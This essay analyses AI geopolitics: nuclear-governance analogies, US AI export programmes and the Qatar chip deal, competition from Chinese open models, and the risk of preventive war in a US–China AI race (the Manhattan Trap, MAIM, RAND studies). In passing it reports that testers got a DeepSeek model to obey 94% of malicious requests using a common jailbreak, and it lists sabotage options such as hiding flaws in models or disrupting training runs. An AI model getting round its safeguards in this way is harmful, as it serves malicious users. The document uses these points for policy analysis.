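*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from the analogy between AI and nuclear technology. The lessons about inspection are the hardest to apply. The Peace Research Center Prague points out that inspectors can measure nuclear material, whereas data and algorithms are much more elusive, and that computing power is the easiest part of AI to monitor. But an inspector who counted the chips in a data centre would still not know whether they were being used to design medicines or track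 dissidents.

AI also has no obvious equivalent of weapons-grade uranium. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to less than 5%, while bombs typically use about 90%, so inspectors can look for highly enriched uranium. But the same AI model can write software for both a hospital and the secret police.

RWTH Aachen's *Can Nuclear History Serve as a Laboratory* replies that the nuclear line was less clear than it looks now. Most proliferation crises were disputes about where the line lay, and governments settled on limits they were willing to accept. India's "peaceful" nuclear explosion fits this account. Governments could negotiate limits for AI too, and Hatz suggests basing them on "if-then commitments", under which development continues unless tests reveal one of the dangerous abilities the parties listed in advance. This might work for bioweapons or cyberattacks, but it would do much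 less against repression, because police can use quite ordinary AI for that.

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* objects that AI is a general-purpose technology and that the nuclear comparison puts too much emphasis on weapons and too little on economic growth. That difference makes access to AI a stronger incentive than access to nuclear power, because most countries have managed without nuclear power but few would want to manage without AI. Refusing access would also do more harm and give the excluded countries a stronger reason to look for AI elsewhere.

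The coalition's main advantage over the nuclear suppliers is that it can take some of the benefits back:

- *Access to a model over the internet.* The company that runs the model can end access within minutes.
- *Chips in an American-run data centre abroad.* The operator can cut off a customer, though the host government could seize the building.
- *Chips that the buyer owns.* They keep working after a quarrel, but the seller can withhold replacements and newer models.
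- *Open weights.* Anyone who has downloaded them can keep using them indefinitely.

The November 2026 rule on remote access extends American control to chips already abroad, but only as a legal duty, and the chips would work just as well if their owner ignored it. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the Bureau of Industry and Security used to say its controls did not cover the service of providing computing power. The bureau had also supported a bill to give it that authority, which makes the rule easier to challenge in court.

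If India had used an AI model running in Virginia instead of a reactor, the United States could have switched it off in 1974, but India would have kept whatever the model had already helped it design. Cutting off access prevents only future misuse, so the coalition still needs to choose its customers carefully. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) warned that exporting powerful AI even to friendly countries could lead to theft, misuse by authoritarian governments and leaks to the Chinese military.

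### From quotas to promotion

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 was the first American attempt to decide who should get advanced AI worldwide. It sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies, including Britain, Japan and the Netherlands, could buy chips almost without limit. China, Russia and other countries under an American arms embargo could buy none. All other countries, from Switzerland and Poland to India and the UAE, each faced a default cap equivalent to about 50,000 advanced chips through 2027.

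A government in the middle tier could double its cap by signing an agreement with Washington on export controls and technology security. Companies could also get larger allowances by meeting strict security standards. The rule therefore offered graduated rewards for protecting technology, but not for democratic reform. Critics said the rule insulted friendly countries and would drive them to Chinese suppliers.

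The Trump administration agreed with the critics. In May 2025 it announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it, but it did not formally repeal it until November 2026 (A&O Shearman, *BIS Interim Final Rule*, 2026).

Vice-President JD Vance had set out the new approach at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. He said he had come to talk about opportunity, not AI safety, and that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future. He wanted American AI to be the world's standard and the United States to be other countries' preferred partner. He criticised European technology rules and warned that countries that bought from authoritarian suppliers would be chaining themselves to a master who wanted to control their information systems.

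The White House turned the speech into policy on 23 July 2025 with its AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*. The plan describes a race for global dominance in which whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and gain the economic and military benefits. One of its three parts, on diplomacy and security, proposes exporting American hardware, models, software, applications and standards to every country willing to join "America's AI alliance", on the grounds that countries that can't get American AI will turn to America's rivals. The same part calls for stricter enforcement of the chip controls and for pressure on allies to match them.

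The same day, President Trump signed Executive Order 14320 to promote exports of the "American AI technology stack", meaning everything an AI service needs, from chips to finished applications. Baker Botts' *U.S. Launches American AI Exports Program* lists the order's goals as advancing American leadership and reducing other countries' dependence on AI from foreign adversaries. The Commerce Department had 90 days to set up a programme, and launched it on 21 October 2025.

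### How an export package works

The detailed rules are in the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026). A package goes through five stages:

1. *Forming a team.* An American company, called the anchor member, assembles a consortium that can supply all five layers: hardware and cloud services; data pipelines; models; security; and applications for uses such as health care or government. It names the countries it wants to sell to but does not need a buyer.
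2. *Showing that the package is American.* American content should normally make up at least 51% of the hardware's value, and Americans should normally own at least 51% of the company behind the model. Companies from China and other "countries of concern" cannot be members, subcontractors or local partners. A consortium can use an open model from a friendly country if a qualifying American company deploys and supports it, but it cannot use a Chinese one.
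3. *Getting approval.* The Commerce Department consults the State, War and Energy Departments and the White House science office, then decides whether the package serves the national interest. It doesn't score proposals or limit their number.
4. *Finding buyers.* American officials present the approved packages to foreign governments and companies as a menu.
5. *Arranging licences and money.* The consortium can ask for federal loans, loan guarantees, equity investment, insurance against political risk or a feasibility study. Approval brings a faster export-licence review and a referral to the agencies that provide finance, but each agency applies its own standards, and approval guarantees neither a licence nor a dollar.

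In exceptional cases, a foreign company can supply the main hardware or the model, but only for a package in its own country. The government calls such companies National Champion Enterprises. A French buyer, for instance, could combine American chips with a French model.

Commerce lists four considerations for approval: compliance with the programme's rules, the aims of the executive order, national security and cybersecurity. The buyer's form of government is not among them. A package has a stronger case if American support could decide whether a buyer chooses American or Chinese technology.

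### What the United States has sold

In March 2026, Axios' *Trump's AI exports program moves to the next phase* (2026) described the programme's rollout as delayed and sometimes confused. Applications opened in April and closed at the end of June. Consortia submitted 78, three times as many as officials had expected, according to IANS's *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026). Officials also warned that the Commerce and State Departments had too few staff for the extra commercial diplomacy. The applications came from companies that wanted federal help with selling, so their number doesn't show how many countries wanted to buy.

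On 16 November, nearly 16 months after Trump signed the order, Commerce approved the first 33 consortia. Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected* points out that they have only 19 anchor companies between them, and that selection does not come with an export contract. From 30 November companies can also apply for help with a single foreign deal, for which they need to provide only the layers that the buyer wants.

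Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) argued in June, in *It’s Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, that the government should use the programme as a tool of statecraft rather than just approve deals that companies would have made anyway. One of the first packages suggests that they were right to worry about such deals. Stan (2026), in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*, reports that the software company is offering its own cloud platform and AI agents, and that by its own account its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries. Federal help may win Salesforce more customers, but foreign governments were buying from it before the programme existed.

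The largest exports have come from separate government agreements, mostly with the Gulf monarchies. On 23 November 2026, the U.S. Department of Commerce said it would authorise exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips to Qatar through 2028 (*Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar*). Qatar's national AI company can get 100,000 of them, twice the Diffusion Rule's default cap for a whole country, and American-run data centres can get the rest. The conditions in the announcement cover physical security, remote access and checks on customers. The deal permits these exports but doesn't guarantee them, so Qatar could receive far fewer chips.

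At almost the same time as it approved the 33 consortia, Commerce made it harder to supply some of their possible customers. The November rule requires licences to sell AI chips to Brazil and four South-East Asian countries, as *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes, but it exempts qualifying American companies there. A Brazilian hospital may therefore find it easier to rent computing power from an American company than to own the chips, which would shift some control from the hospital to Washington.

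### How this differs from the entente strategy

| | Entente strategy | US export policy |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Win over most of the world, isolate the rivals and bring them to terms | Keep American leadership and reduce reliance on adversaries' AI |
| Conditions on buyers | Support for promoting democracy; since 2026, also safeguards against repression | Secure the chips, check customers and prevent diversion |
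| Autocracies | Can join gradually if they meet the coalition's standards | Friendly ones can buy, case by case |
| Safety rules | Members adopt compatible rules for dangerous AI | Governments should avoid heavy regulation; testing is mainly for national security |
| Measure of success | Leverage over members and rivals | Exports, and the share of the world using American AI |

The two overlap a good deal. Anthropic treats the global spread of American AI as one of four fronts in the competition with China, and praises the Action Plan for promoting exports. It considers model quality more important than adoption, but warns that China could make up for weaker models by getting cheap, subsidised ones adopted everywhere. The Commerce Department sometimes describes aims beyond sales too. One of its officials said the programme would help to build the world's AI infrastructure on American "technology,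 standards, and values", according to the International Trade Administration.

The two aims conflict over whether to attach conditions to sales. A government that measures success by market share will see any condition that loses a sale as a drawback. In Amodei's strategy, an unconditional sale wastes part of the carrot, because the coalition provides the benefit without getting a political commitment in return. The Qatar deal is a success in terms of market share, but the promises it has produced cover security and not how Qatar will use AI on its own people.

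Market share can still give the United States leverage later. A country whose hospitals, tax office and army all run on American AI would hesitate to defy Washington, even if it had signed no agreement. The United States has this leverage only if the country can't easily change suppliers, and cheap Chinese models are making that easier.

### Cheaper Chinese models

Customers who run an open model themselves pay for chips and electricity but not for each use. Researchers at MIT and Hugging Face found that Chinese developers accounted for about 17% of open-model downloads in the year to August 2025, slightly more than American developers. On OpenRouter, which gives programmers access to many companies' models, Chinese open models' share of use grew from about 1% in late 2024 to nearly 30% in some weeks of 2025, and averaged about 13%.

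These figures are over a year old and probably overstate how widely businesses and governments use Chinese models. Many people download a model and never use it, and OpenRouter's customers are mostly programmers who can switch between models in seconds. Anthropic, which competes with the Chinese developers, said in May 2026 that large organisations were adopting Chinese open models more slowly than the best closed models.

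China also offers money and equipment. The Associated Press lists Nigeria, Zambia, Ghana and Bangladesh among the largest recipients of China's official grants and loans for projects that use AI. It also cites Pew Research Center surveys in which people in middle-income countries increasingly trusted China on AI and its regulation. The Hindustan Times article *Trump administration to name Nvidia, Microsoft among over two dozen* describes Huawei expanding aggressively in Europe and Latin America.

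For many purposes, a model six to eight months behind the frontier is good enough. A ministry that wants to translate forms or answer questions about benefits gains little from the world's best model and may care more about the price. The coalition's advantage is larger for work at the limit of what AI can do, such as finding flaws in software or designing drugs. If AI keeps improving quickly, more of its economic value may come from such work, and a gap of a few months could matter more to customers.

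American companies can also compete on safety. In 2025, US government testers found that a DeepSeek model obeyed 94% of openly malicious requests when they used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. A government buying AI for schools or hospitals might care about this, although a repressive government might prefer a model that refuses fewer requests.

The Chinese alternative also has weaknesses. China can't yet supply enough good chips to run its models abroad, so customers such as Saudi Arabia's Humain may run them on American hardware. The United States keeps some influence over such a customer through future chip supplies, but can't cut off its access to the model. If Chinese developers release fewer of their best models openly, the free models could fall further behind, and customers of the better ones would depend on a foreign supplier again.

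### Dependence on Washington

Buyers' main objection to American AI is that the US government could cut off their access, as the June 2026 order on two of Anthropic's models showed. A country that builds its public services around an American model could face a similar order during a trade dispute unrelated to AI, and would have little time to find a replacement.

Atoms for Peace ran into the same problem. In 1974 the US government stopped taking new orders for enriched uranium because its plants were fully booked. Brazil was building an American reactor and now doubted it could count on American fuel. The next year Brazil made a deal with West Germany that included technology for enriching uranium and extracting plutonium, which the United States had refused to supply. By becoming an unreliable supplier, the United States lost influence over what Brazil bought and pushed it towards more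 dangerous technology.

Supporters can reply that every alternative also involves dependence. Few countries can build frontier models themselves, and a customer of Huawei has to trust Beijing. American companies have a strong commercial reason to keep serving foreign customers, and a government that casually cut those customers off would damage its own export industry. The export programme also lets a foreign company supply the model in its home country, so Washington can withdraw fewer layers.

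This reply is reasonable about the companies, but buyers fear decisions that the government makes, such as the June order. Beijing's poor record also does little to reassure a country that can download a Chinese model and run it without anyone's permission.

The earlier numbers give a rough estimate of the cut-off risk a buyer would accept. If American AI is worth 100 a year, the Chinese alternative is worth 80, and a sudden cut-off would cost the buyer 200, the buyer is better off with American AI as long as the chance of a cut-off is below 20/200, or 10% a year. If the Chinese alternative improves to 90, the limit falls to 5%. Political conditions also reduce American AI's advantage over the alternative, so a buyer that already fears a cut-off can accept fewer of them.

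The coalition could reassure buyers by promising not to cut them off without a long notice period, or by letting trusted governments keep an encrypted copy of a model in their own country. In the 1950s, as Hatz notes, the United States used its nuclear lead to make binding commitments, which helped make its offer attractive. But a promise not to withdraw AI during a quarrel also gives up some of the leverage the coalition wants from supplying it. The United States has not yet offered buyers such a guarantee, and its export programme's call for proposals doesn't even guarantee American sellers a licence.

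## What the rival may do before the lead is decisive

The export programme targets countries that have not chosen a side, but China has chosen one and can respond while the coalition pulls ahead. Amodei's 2024 essay describes the offer the coalition would eventually make to its adversaries, but contains little about what they might do before then. His strategy assumes that China will race regardless of what the United States does, cannot catch up through its own work or by theft, and will accept a lesser place rather than fight.

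### What the strategy assumes about China

If China would race anyway, American restraint would only give it the lead. DeepSeek and Alibaba both say they want to build AGI or something beyond it, which is some evidence that China would. But the Chinese government seems to have different priorities. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 sets targets for how widely people and businesses use AI. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, says most reports on Chinese official thinking agree that experts there see the competition as gradual. These experts do not expect to fall suddenly and hopelessly behind, and they consider widespread use as important as having the best model. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, says influential people in China seem more sceptical than their American counterparts that language models will lead to superintelligence.

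These are second-hand accounts, and a government that did consider AGI decisive would have good reason to keep quiet about it. Even if Beijing now cares mostly about using AI in factories and hospitals, it might start a crash programme if it saw Washington start one. American strategists would then take this as proof that China had always meant to race.

The American advantage in chips is the best reason to think China cannot catch up. The United States has perhaps 11 to 16 times as much computing power as China, and Chinese models have not overtaken American ones. But they have stayed within six to eight months of them, partly by copying, and stealing a frontier model's weights could close the gap overnight. The assumption that China cannot catch up therefore depends on American companies protecting their models from theft much better than they probably can at present.

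China has accepted a lesser place before. In the 1990s, China and Russia were both far weaker than the United States, and neither attacked it. But both had nuclear weapons, so their survival did not depend on American goodwill. A decisive lead in AI might take that protection away. Japan's leaders, however, started a war in 1941 that they were likely to lose, because they thought waiting would be worse.

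The strategy also depends on Chinese leaders believing that the coalition's lead will be decisive, since otherwise they have little reason to accept the coalition's terms. But that belief also gives them a strong reason to prevent the lead while they still can.

### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, build a whole argument on this problem. Amodei and Aschenbrenner are among the people they are answering, and they begin by accepting two assumptions behind the case for racing:

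1. The first state to build superintelligence gets a decisive military advantage. For this to happen, superintelligence would have to improve the state's forces very suddenly and undermine its rivals' nuclear deterrents.
2. States act rationally, put their own survival first and understand what superintelligence would mean for them.

The case for racing assumes that superintelligence would give a decisive advantage and that China understands this. If it gave no such advantage, the United States could tolerate coming second, and if China did not understand the advantage, it would have no reason to race. But if China does understand it, it would see an American project as a threat to its survival. It might decide that a limited attack on data centres or chip factories was less dangerous than waiting, as long as it expected the war to stay limited. It would have to attack before the project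 succeeded, because afterwards it could no longer deter the United States.

Katzke and Futerman consider three ways in which the United States might race without a serious risk of war, and reject them all:

- China might not have realised how important superintelligence is. In that case it is not racing, and the United States has no need to race either.
- The United States might hide its progress. But the project's energy use, construction, supply chains and recruitment would probably give it away.
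- China might think it had a good enough chance of winning to leave the American project alone. The race would then be so close that the United States could not afford to slow down for safety.

If Chinese spies can steal the research, China keeps up and the coalition's lead never becomes decisive. Better security can prevent the theft, but it gives China more reason to attack.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a "trust dilemma", in which each would prefer that neither raced but will race if it expects the other to. In their illustration, each gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If a country thinks the other will hold back with probability p, its expected payoff is 10p from holding back and 2p + (1 − p) from racing, so it should hold back if p is above 1/9.

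Cooperation looks easy with these payoffs mainly because winning alone is worth only 2. Katzke and Futerman set that value low because they think even the winner would risk war, loss of control and the end of its own democracy. Amodei would presumably set it much higher. If winning alone is worth 9, a country should hold back only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same. If winning alone is worth more than 10, the country should race whatever it expects the other to do.

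Even two countries that wanted to hold back would need to check on each other. Katzke and Futerman think inspectors could distinguish a superintelligence project from ordinary AI. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe disagree in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). They say civilian and military AI are so alike that inspectors would have to examine each country's commercial and military secrets, which neither would want to reveal.

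### If progress is gradual or hard to see

The trap works best if superintelligence arrives as a sudden leap. Mazarr expects many small steps, with AI improving much faster in some fields than in others. New discoveries would need testing and new weapons would need factories, so many of the benefits would take years to arrive. A follower would have time to respond, and the leader might never be able to impose its will.

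Katzke and Futerman accept that gradual progress would probably leave nobody with a decisive advantage. China would then have much less reason to attack, but the United States would also have much less reason to race. In an intermediate case, a leader might pull away slowly until its lead was decisive. They call this unlikely in a footnote, because rivals would see it coming and could steal from the leader or attack it long before then, and because gradual gains tend to spread across borders. But if rivals respond early, the danger of conflict just comes sooner.

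The trap therefore applies more strongly to some supporters than to others. Aschenbrenner expected the rapid and decisive leap that the trap requires. In 2024 Amodei expected a more gradual advance and asked only for a clear lead, which gives China less to fear but the coalition less bargaining power. By 2026 his view of the pace was much closer to Aschenbrenner's, so the trap applies more strongly to him than it did in 2024.

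A gradual race also gives an attacker no obvious moment to strike. Delaney suggests the United States could add chips and enlarge its training runs little by little, so that no single step seemed worth a war. This would make open war less likely but do little to discourage spying and minor sabotage, which don't need a major provocation.

Some kinds of progress are also hard for outsiders to see. Satellites can find a large data centre, but they can't detect a new algorithm or show how good the model inside is, and a developer may keep its best model private. China could therefore fail to notice an American advance in time to attack, or it could overestimate American progress and attack a project that was years from success.

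In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps considers a long period of such uncertainty more dangerous than AGI itself, because governments may misjudge each other's abilities and intentions. She suggests that a faster and more transparent race could be safer. Miles Brundage argues in the same collection that speed is dangerous because it makes developers careless, and that a state might feel it had to strike first if it thought its deterrent was about to become useless. Transparency helps only if it reveals something reassuring. If clear evidence showed that the United States was three months from a decisive lead, China would no longer be uncertain, but it would know how little time it had left to act.

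James Fearon, another contributor, doubts that AGI could disarm a nuclear power. An attacker would have to destroy nearly all of the other side's weapons in an operation it could never fully test. The defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably, keep its command systems off any network and find other ways to deliver warheads. If Fearon is right, a lead in AI would not let either country conquer the other, and both would have less reason to race or attack. But this would restrain them only if their leaders agreed with him. Chinese leaders who merely feared that their deterrent was about to fail might still act.

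### Why a promise may not be enough

The coalition could try to remove China's motive for acting before the lead is decisive by promising to treat it well. But the coalition would make this promise while China could still harm it, and would have to keep the promise after China had lost that ability. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, and Fearon described it in 1995 as one reason rational states fight wars that leave both sides worse off.

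In a hypothetical example with two periods, China can still interfere with the American lead during the first. In the second, the lead is decisive unless China has already acted.

| China's choice | Before | After | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait, with no promise or a broken one | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Act now | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Wait, and the coalition keeps its promise | 40 | 35 | 75 |

By acting, China loses 10 in the first period, perhaps through sanctions and lost trade, but prevents a much larger loss in the second. China would do better still if it waited and the coalition kept a promise to give it 35. Once China has waited, though, the coalition could keep 25 for itself by giving China only 10 instead, and nothing compels it to honor the promise. China acts now because it expects this.

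China does not have to be certain that the coalition will keep its promise. If it thinks the chance is q, waiting is worth 50 + 25q, which is more than the 60 from acting now if q is above 40%. The risk of war also makes acting less attractive. Suppose that acting now might start a war that left China with nothing in either period. Even without a promise, China should wait if the chance of such a war is above one in six. If China thought there was a 20% chance that the coalition would keep its promise, a war risk of a little over 8% would be enough, though neither the promise nor the risk would be enough alone.

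Delaney finds it hard to imagine anything the United States could say or do before gaining a decisive lead that would bind it afterwards, because other countries could no longer put real pressure on it. Past American attempts to change foreign governments would also make China suspicious. Aschenbrenner proposes promising not to interfere in China's affairs, but Amodei wants democracies to use AI to "disrupt and degrade" autocracies from within. A Chinese official who read both essays might well put q below 40%.

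The winner might keep its word out of self-interest. Delaney distinguishes between an advantage that lets a country defeat any opponent and one that lets it do so while losing almost nothing. With only the first, the United States might prefer trade to a confrontation that diverted resources from a booming economy or left a few of its cities at risk from surviving Chinese missiles. So a promise is easier to believe when the lead is large but not overwhelming.

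### What China could do

Espionage is probably China's least risky option. It shortens the lead without slowing the leader down, and countries rarely go to war over spying. Karl Mueller, a RAND researcher who also contributed to the collection, thinks China might be content to let Americans reach AGI first, then steal the results and put the technology to better use. In that case, attacking American laboratories would make no sense, because it would destroy research that China planned to copy.

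Running a stolen model still takes chips. If China has a sixteenth of America's computing power and devotes the same share of it to running the model, it can run only about a sixteenth as many copies. If those copies are doing AI research, the United States could start to pull ahead again from the day of the theft. Strict security could prevent the theft, but Katzke and Futerman point out that it might deter talented researchers and concentrate the project in a few places that an enemy could attack more easily.

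Sabotage would slow the leader down. Hackers could interfere with a training run, or hide a flaw in a model that its owners might not find. Even a false claim of tampering might have some of the same effect, because the American armed forces would hesitate to rely on a model they suspected. In Delaney's more violent examples, China could secretly hire American criminals to cut fibre-optic cables, damage a data centre's grid connection or blow up the data centre, and it could assassinate leading researchers.

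An attacker that expects to stay hidden has little fear of retaliation. Mueller notes, though, that the attacks easiest to hide tend to do the least damage. Sabotage that set a project back a month might go unpunished, while a campaign that delayed it a year would be much harder to disguise. But the measured American lead is only six to eight months, so a few small delays could use up much of it.

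China could also put pressure on Taiwan, which it claims as its territory. TSMC makes most of the world's best AI chips there, although it has begun making some in Arizona. A blockade would do little to stop a project weeks from success, because American companies could keep using the chips they already had, but it would do more damage a year or two earlier. If no new chips arrived, the 15-fold yearly growth assumed in the earlier calculation of leads would fall to threefold, all of it from better algorithms.

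China would suffer too, because the Nvidia chips that its companies buy, smuggle or rent mostly come from the same factories. But the more successfully the United States keeps these chips out of China, the less China has to lose by stopping their production. Tighter export controls could therefore both lengthen the lead and make Taiwan less safe. Beijing would also weigh a blockade's threat to China's trade, the risk of war with the United States, and its reasons for wanting Taiwan that have nothing to do with AI.

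Mueller thinks that if the United States and China went to war over Taiwan for reasons unrelated to AI, either might attack the other's AI industry to gain leverage or weaken its armed forces. Delaney agrees that sabotage on American soil would seem less outlandish once fighting had begun.

An open attack on American data centres would be the most dangerous course. China could hit some of them with conventional missiles, but it could not do so anonymously and would have to expect retaliation. It could also explode a nuclear weapon high above the United States, which might disable electronics across much of the country. This could set American AI back by years, but it would also damage hospitals and power grids, and Washington might see it as the start of a full nuclear war.

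Data centres abroad are easier to reach, and attacking them is less certain to provoke a nuclear power. Iran damaged two of Amazon's in the UAE in March 2026, but it was already at war with the United States, so this does not show that a country would start a war to destroy them. Katzke and Futerman also cite a war game about an AI race in which the countries that were behind regularly resorted to military force. Players in such a game know that the scenario is about decisive AI and that they will not die if they are wrong, so the game probably exaggerates how readily real leaders would attack.

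### Mutual assured AI malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that the threat of sabotage could keep the peace. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time, and Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google. Three months before the paper, Schmidt had co-written the Hoover Institution's call for a democratic advantage in AI.

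Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang consider a country that sees a rival about to build superintelligence. If the rival loses control of it, everyone is in danger. If the rival keeps control, it can dominate everyone else. Either way, the country has reason to sabotage the project, with cyberattacks at first and missiles if necessary. Because each great power knows the others would do this, none dares to bid for sole control. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Their strategy also includes keeping dangerous AI from terrorists and staying competitive.

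Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang believe that the great powers are already in this position and that governments should make it more stable. If they are right, the United States could lead in AI, but China would damage its project before the lead became decisive, and the entente strategy would stop before its last stage.

Delaney divides the prediction into three claims and gives his own estimate of each, assuming that the ones before it are true:

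1. China will expect to lose nearly all of its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (about 70%).
2. China will respond with attacks that delay American AI by at least six months (about 60%).
3. The United States will back down rather than risk a world war (about 60%).

Multiplying the three probabilities gives about a 25% chance that MAIM works as its supporters predict. The same numbers give about a 17% chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China attacks effectively and the United States refuses to back down. These are one person's guesses, but they imply that MAIM would lead to a confrontation between nuclear powers twice for every three times it restrained the leader.

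Mazarr thinks the threat is not credible. Neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, and neither is likely to have intelligence good enough to justify starting a war. A country that reached superintelligence before the attack came might also be able to block it. Delaney adds that developers could move their chips underground or spread a training run across many sites. But he thinks this would be slow and expensive, and that the delay might give China time to catch up.

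Another difficulty is that nobody knows when to attack, because an AI project becomes dangerous gradually, without an event as unmistakable as a nuclear missile launch. Mazarr and his RAND colleagues fear that each side would watch the other with growing paranoia, in what they call a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Delaney replies that an unclear limit can still deter. Russia does not know exactly which incursion would lead a NATO country to shoot down one of its aircraft, but it would probably be bolder if it knew that none would. China could also start with small cyberattacks, which would show how worried it was and leave time to negotiate.

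The reply works better for a slow contest than a fast one, because small attacks and negotiations take months. Mazarr's deeper objection is that the Cold War comparison is backwards. Nuclear deterrence was stable because each side could retaliate even after the worst possible attack, so neither gained by striking first. Under MAIM, a country is safe only if it strikes before its rival finishes its AI project.

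MAIM also conflicts with the entente strategy over security. Amodei and Aschenbrenner want American companies to protect their models as well as possible. Delaney points out that someone who wanted MAIM to work might leave security below the highest level, so that China could see what was happening and stop it with a cyberattack instead of a missile. They might also build data centres far from towns and military bases, so that an attack would kill fewer people. A president who promised to win the race seems unlikely to agree to either.

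### How likely a preventive war is

RAND researchers have done the most detailed work on whether the race could lead to a preventive war, which a state starts because it expects to be weaker later. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) examined three scenarios and judged the probability of war to be low in absolute terms. They reached the same conclusion in a later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*.

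Their framework has four variables, which Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes. They match the numbers in the two-period example fairly well:

- *The expected shift in power.* This is China's fall from 40 to 10 if it waits.
- *How well an attack would work.* This determines whether China really gets 30 in the second period.
- *What an attack would cost.* This includes the 10 that China gives up at once and the risk of a larger war.
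- *Whether conflict seems inevitable.* A China that expected the winner to make excessive demands would put little faith in its promise.

The rival is under the most pressure to attack when its leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and a decisive military advantage, and the first country to get it to keep that advantage. The pressure is weaker if armies and economies take a long time to absorb the technology, because the rival can still hope to catch up.

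Burdette and Demelash also found that a state was more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. One plausible reason is that a country that already has AGI knows what it can do and has better means of attack, while a country trying to prevent a rival's monopoly has to act on a forecast. Under the entente strategy, the likelier attacker could therefore be the United States, which might bomb or sabotage a Chinese project that was about to catch up. Amodei does not propose such an attack, but a coalition that believed its safety depended on staying ahead would be tempted to launch one. If China expected this, it would have another reason to act first.

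Mueller describes three kinds of measures that can make an attack on American AI less attractive: protecting the targets, threatening to punish the attacker, and making peace more appealing. Dispersing and fortifying data centres is expensive but threatens nobody. Threats of punishment are harder to get right. If the United States promised only to destroy Chinese data centres in return, a China that was losing the race might gladly accept the exchange, because the United States would lose more. A larger threat would deter more if China believed it, but would also look more like preparation for war.

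Frelinger and Mueller propose making American AI hard to disrupt and preparing to counter an enemy's AI-enabled forces, whoever is ahead. Mazarr would add formal promises by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI projects, and also wants the United States to avoid falling decisively behind. A coalition could adopt most of this while it pursued a lead. The promises would be harder, because China would have to believe that they still applied once it was losing. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) models the race as a series of games and finds that shared dangers, such as misuse and loss of control, could create conditions for cooperation.

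Mueller also advises a country that is ahead not to oversell the military power of AGI to a nervous rival. Supporters of the entente strategy would find this advice hard to follow. Amodei has written of "robust military superiority", and RAND's own Jim Mitre told a Senate committee in March 2025 that AGI might produce a "decisive wonder weapon", as The Washington Times (2025) reported. Such language helps persuade Congress and voters that a lead is worth paying for, but it could also alarm officials in Beijing.

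## Turning a lead into terms

If the coalition gets ahead without a war, it still has to persuade China to accept its terms. A better model won't do that unless it lets the coalition harm or benefit China in ways that China can't block or match with AI a few months older. Amodei's essay doesn't explain how a lead in models would provide either his stick or his carrot.

Bauschard finds the same gap in warnings about a Chinese lead. Building AI-driven drones takes minerals, factories, engineers and supply lines as well as a good model. The United States might have the model that solves the hardest mathematics problem while China uses AI in more factories, vehicles and hospitals. He thinks a lead matters when it changes what one country can do to the other, such as launch cyberattacks that the victim can't detect or recover from.

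### Four routes from capability to power

Supporters mostly have four routes in mind. The estimates below are rough judgements that assume China stays close enough to copy what works.

| Route | Lead it probably needs | Time to field | Main obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber operations | Months | Days to months | Repairs, isolated networks, the rival's own AI |
| Weapons research | Two years or more | Months for new software in old weapons, years for new weapons | Testing, factories, parts, training |
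| Economic growth | Three years or more | Years | Construction, energy, copying |
| Faster AI research | Months, if the gap then widens | Almost at once | Chips, time for experiments, theft, loss of control |

Cyber operations are the quickest to field because software needs no factory. A few months' lead could be enough if the coalition's better model finds flaws that Chinese models miss. But this advantage is hard to bargain with, because to make a threat convincing the coalition would have to show what it can break into, and Chinese engineers would then fix the flaws. The damage may also be too small to change a government's mind. The Stuxnet worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, wrecked about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010, but Iran replaced them and went on enriching uranium. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that even in wartime,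 states with leading cyber forces have carried out few very damaging attacks. AI might change that, but it would also help defenders.

New weapons take longer because, although AI could shorten the design work, armies would still have to test the weapons, build them in large numbers and learn to use them. Ukraine needed about two years of war to raise its drone production from a few thousand a year to more than a million. China also makes most of the world's small drones, so a coalition with better models could still have fewer drones to run them on. The coalition would gain more quickly by putting better software into the missiles, sensors and drones it already has.

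For the economic route, suppose AI raises the coalition's growth to 30% a year, far above anything a large economy has sustained, while China grows at 5%. The coalition's economy would take a little over three years to double relative to China's. If China got the same AI after eight months and then grew just as fast, the coalition's economy would gain only 15% relative to China's. With a two-year lead, it would gain 53%. That would help in a long rivalry, but China could still refuse the coalition's terms.

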